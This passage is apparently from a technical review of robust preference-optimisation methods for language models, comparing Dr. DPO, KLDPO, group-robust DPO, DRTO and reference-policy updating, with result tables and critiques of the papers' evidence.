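Here h is the log-likelihood, which is minus the loss, so maximising it finds the distribution with the lowest loss, although Wu and colleagues say this optimises against "worst-case pairwise scenarios". The weights are proportional to exp(h/β′) = exp(−loss/β′), where β′ is the temperature.

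The paper's own example confirms the sign. It has two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the second higher because the pair is mislabelled. At β′ = 0.1 the density ratios are about 2 and 0, which lowers the average loss from 0.55 to 0.10. These ratios can't be the worst case, because the worst-case average loss is at least as high as the average loss on the original data.

This also affects Dr. DPO's guarantee, a theorem that assumes bounded log-likelihoods and bounds the loss on a nearby distribution by the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows. The bound holds for the distribution the method selects but not for nearby distributions in general, since the Dr. DPO loss in this example is about 0.17, while the average loss on the unweighted data is 0.55.

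The table compares the methods on three pairs with losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.6, at a temperature of 1. The last three rows show each pair's share of the total gradient if the pairs are otherwise alike. These shares include the factor 1 − P that the DPO gradient already contains, where P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice.

| | Loss 0.3 | Loss 0.7 | Loss 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
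| P, probability of the recorded choice | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Weight, DPO | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weight, KLDPO | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Weight, Dr. DPO | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Share of the push, DPO | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Share of the push, KLDPO | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Share of the push, Dr. DPO | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

At this temperature, the gradient from each pair in Dr. DPO is proportional to P · (1 − P), which is largest when P = 0.5 and the model favours neither response. Pairs that the model ranks confidently, whether with the label or against it, therefore have little effect on training, whereas KLDPO gives the most weight to pairs ranked against the label.

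Which method is better depends on why the third pair's loss is high. If the pair comes from a neglected group of users, its weight should go up, as it does in KLDPO, whereas Dr. DPO discards the group's opinion. But if the rater clicked the wrong button, KLDPO gives more weight to a mistake, and Dr. DPO is the better choice. The losses alone can't distinguish these cases, but group labels or several judgements of the same pair could. Using a network to output the weights might also help, since this was less affected by label noise in earlier tests, but only if the group has a recognisable pattern.

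Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, after reversing some of the recorded choices at random. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to the answer marked as preferred in the data. rDPO is a method that corrects for an assumed rate of wrong labels.

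| Method | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, 40% reversed | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63% | 55.23% | 54.36% | 49.00% |
| rDPO | 64.37% | 57.11% | 52.15% | 53.54% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22% | 58.83% | 56.67% | 61.65% |

Dr. DPO leads throughout, but most of its lead in accuracy is already present with the original labels (2.6 points, compared with 3.6 when 40% of labels are reversed). Wu and colleagues plausibly attribute the lead on the original data to wrong labels already in it. It is harder to explain why Dr. DPO has a higher win rate after training with 40% of labels reversed than with the original labels. Without a measure of variation between runs, I would put little weight on the win rates.

 

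Each method's tests also favour its own assumption. Wu and colleagues reversed labels at random, so a high loss did mean a wrong label, and they did not include a neglected group. By contrast, the benchmark experiment by Xu and colleagues had few doubtful labels, because a reward model labelled the best and worst of ten answers.

### Groups of raters

If the data record who made each choice, the adversary can assign weights to groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the highest DPO loss over groups such as countries or company teams. Their abbreviation for the method, GRPO, is also the usual one for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method.

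They add each rater's group to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer each group differently. In the earlier example, it no longer has to compromise between short and long answers. The group weights then matter mainly when groups differ in size or difficulty and the model has too little data or capacity to serve them all well.

The weights follow Group DRO's update, computed from one pair at a time. The algorithm draws groups in proportion to their size, so it multiplies each pair's loss by N/N_g to keep small groups from counting for less, where N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number in that pair's group. After T steps, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters is within a constant times 1/√T of the lowest achievable. This bound requires a bounded, convex loss whose slope is also bounded, which holds when only the last layer of the language model is trained.

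In simulations with two groups and 20 random seeds, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training. It also beat weighting each group by the inverse of its size, though the two were close when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weights had no effect.

The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. It used a variant based on IPO, which pulls the difference between the two log policy ratios towards a fixed target, 1/(2β), instead of increasing it without limit. Over five seeds, the robust version had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO. Ramesh and colleagues show the sizes of these gains only in graphs.

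The adversary raised the weights of groups 2 and 5, on which the model performed worst before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five, so weighting by inverse size would have lowered its weight.

Grouping by country can miss minority opinions within a country, because the preferred answer in each pair is the most common one there. An opinion held by 40% of Egyptians, for example, may never appear as preferred. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

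### Spans of an answer

Weights can also apply to parts of an answer. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, propose DRTO, which extends Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). RTO trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, but assigns a reward to each token. Part of that reward is log(π_DPO/π_ref), the log of a policy ratio, where π_DPO is a model already trained with DPO.

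DRTO adds a pair of steps to each update:

1. Cut each sampled answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, at places where the model gave its own next token a probability below 0.05.
2. Average the PPO loss over each span, and apply a KL or chi-squared set to the spans in the batch.

At the start of an update, a token's PPO loss is the negative of its advantage, which measures how much better the token turned out than the model's average choice. The spans with the highest loss are therefore those that turned out worse than expected, so DRTO pushes the model harder to avoid bad steps than to repeat good ones.

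The sets are small enough that the worst tenth of the spans can receive at most 14.5% of the weight with the KL radius of 0.01, and at most 19.5% with the chi-squared radius of 0.1. The theorems assume only finite losses. They apply the usual worst-case formulas for these sets to a fixed batch, so they guarantee nothing about new problems.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 programming prompts. The table shows percentage accuracy on a mathematics test close to the training data (GSM8K), a harder mathematics test (MATH-500), and two programming tests. DAPO is a recent reinforcement-learning method that does not use DRO.

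| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.4 | 17.4 | 69.4 | 40.54 |
| PPO | 73.2 | 17.0 | 68.6 | 37.84 |
| DPO | 73.9 | 20.1 | 70.6 | 24.13 |
| DAPO | 78.0 | 19.4 | 62.6 | 40.93 |
| RTO | 73.2 | 18.0 | 60.6 | 37.84 |
| DRTO, KL | 77.3 | 18.8 | 70.2 | 40.54 |
| DRTO, chi-squared | 78.7 | 22.4 | 69.0 | 39.96 |

The paper's headline gains over RTO are 4.4 points on MATH-500 with the chi-squared version and 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench with the KL version. Each result comes from a single training run. On MATH-500, the gain amounts to 22 of the 500 problems, and the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with a test of 518 problems, which would make the gain 14 problems and smaller than its standard error. On LiveCodeBench, plain supervised fine-tuning ties with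 KL-DRTO, and DAPO scores slightly higher than both.

The settings also differed in the mathematics runs. According to the paper's appendix, RTO used a KL coefficient of 0.01 and collected 256 answers at a time, while DRTO used 0.005 and 512. A lower coefficient lets the policy move further from π_ref, so some of the gain may not come from DRO.

The ablations are more informative about the spans. When Jin and colleagues weighted whole answers instead of spans, chi-squared DRTO scored 18.6% on MATH-500, almost 4 points lower, while the KL version hardly changed. When they applied the same weights to PPO without RTO's token rewards, it scored 14.2% with chi-squared and 15.8% with KL, both below ordinary PPO, so the robust weights don't help on this test by themselves. Training with DRTO took 16% to 17% longer than with RTO.

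### Keeping or updating the reference policy

DPO and the methods built on it usually keep π_ref frozen. According to *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), staying near the reference in RLHF stabilises updates and discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward. A frozen reference also keeps the loss function the same throughout training. The theorems for KLDPO and WDPO rely on this because they concern a worst-case loss defined for one fixed loss function.

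Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested how closely a model should be tied to its reference. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 preference pairs and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
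| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best values are well below the 0.1 that earlier projects used for these models, so a strong tie to the reference model does limit how much the policy can improve. But weakening the tie slightly beyond the best value quickly causes damage.

The density ratios can also rank two answers correctly when the policy's own probabilities rank them wrongly. If the reference model makes the worse answer 100 times as probable as the better one and training reduces this to ten times, the DPO loss falls, but the worse answer is still more probable. At β = 0.1, the Mistral model's policy-to-reference ratios ranked 71.8% of validation pairs correctly, but the policy gave the better answer the higher probability in only 49.5%.

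Some methods drop the reference model, which saves the memory and computation a second model needs. Liu and colleagues point out that these methods need other forms of regularisation. They found that DPO with a well-chosen β outperformed one such method, ORPO, although the ORPO paper had reported better results than DPO. They also found that a stronger reference model helped only when it was similar to the model being trained.

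Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) instead update the reference model during training in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. Their soft update moves the reference's parameters a fraction α of the way towards the policy's at every step, and their hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the policy at fixed intervals. They do this because DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, which moves probability to answers absent from the data. The loss flattens as the margins grow, and they suspect that this makes the shift in probability hard to reverse. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the margins to zero and restores the curvature of the loss.

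*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a different reason: the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference grows until it dominates the loss. This describes RLHF better than DPO, because DPO's loss has no separate penalty and falls as the margin grows.

Gorbatovski and colleagues report that, with GPT-4 as the judge, updating the reference raised DPO's win rate by 8.4% on summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and by 9.5 points on general benchmarks with Llama 3. At the same KL divergence from the original model, the policies with updated references also scored higher for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. These results are good evidence that distance from the starting model isn't harmful in itself, but weaker evidence against a frozen reference, because lowering β also lets the policy move further, and Liu and colleagues show how much a DPO baseline depends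 on β.

Updating the reference would also interfere with DRO weights on the pairs. Immediately after a hard update, every pair has a loss of 0.69 again, so KLDPO and Dr. DPO would both weight all pairs equally until the losses differ. The soft update worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6, which keeps the reference only about one step behind the policy. The losses would then stay close to 0.69 throughout training, giving the adversary almost no basis for weighting pairs differently.
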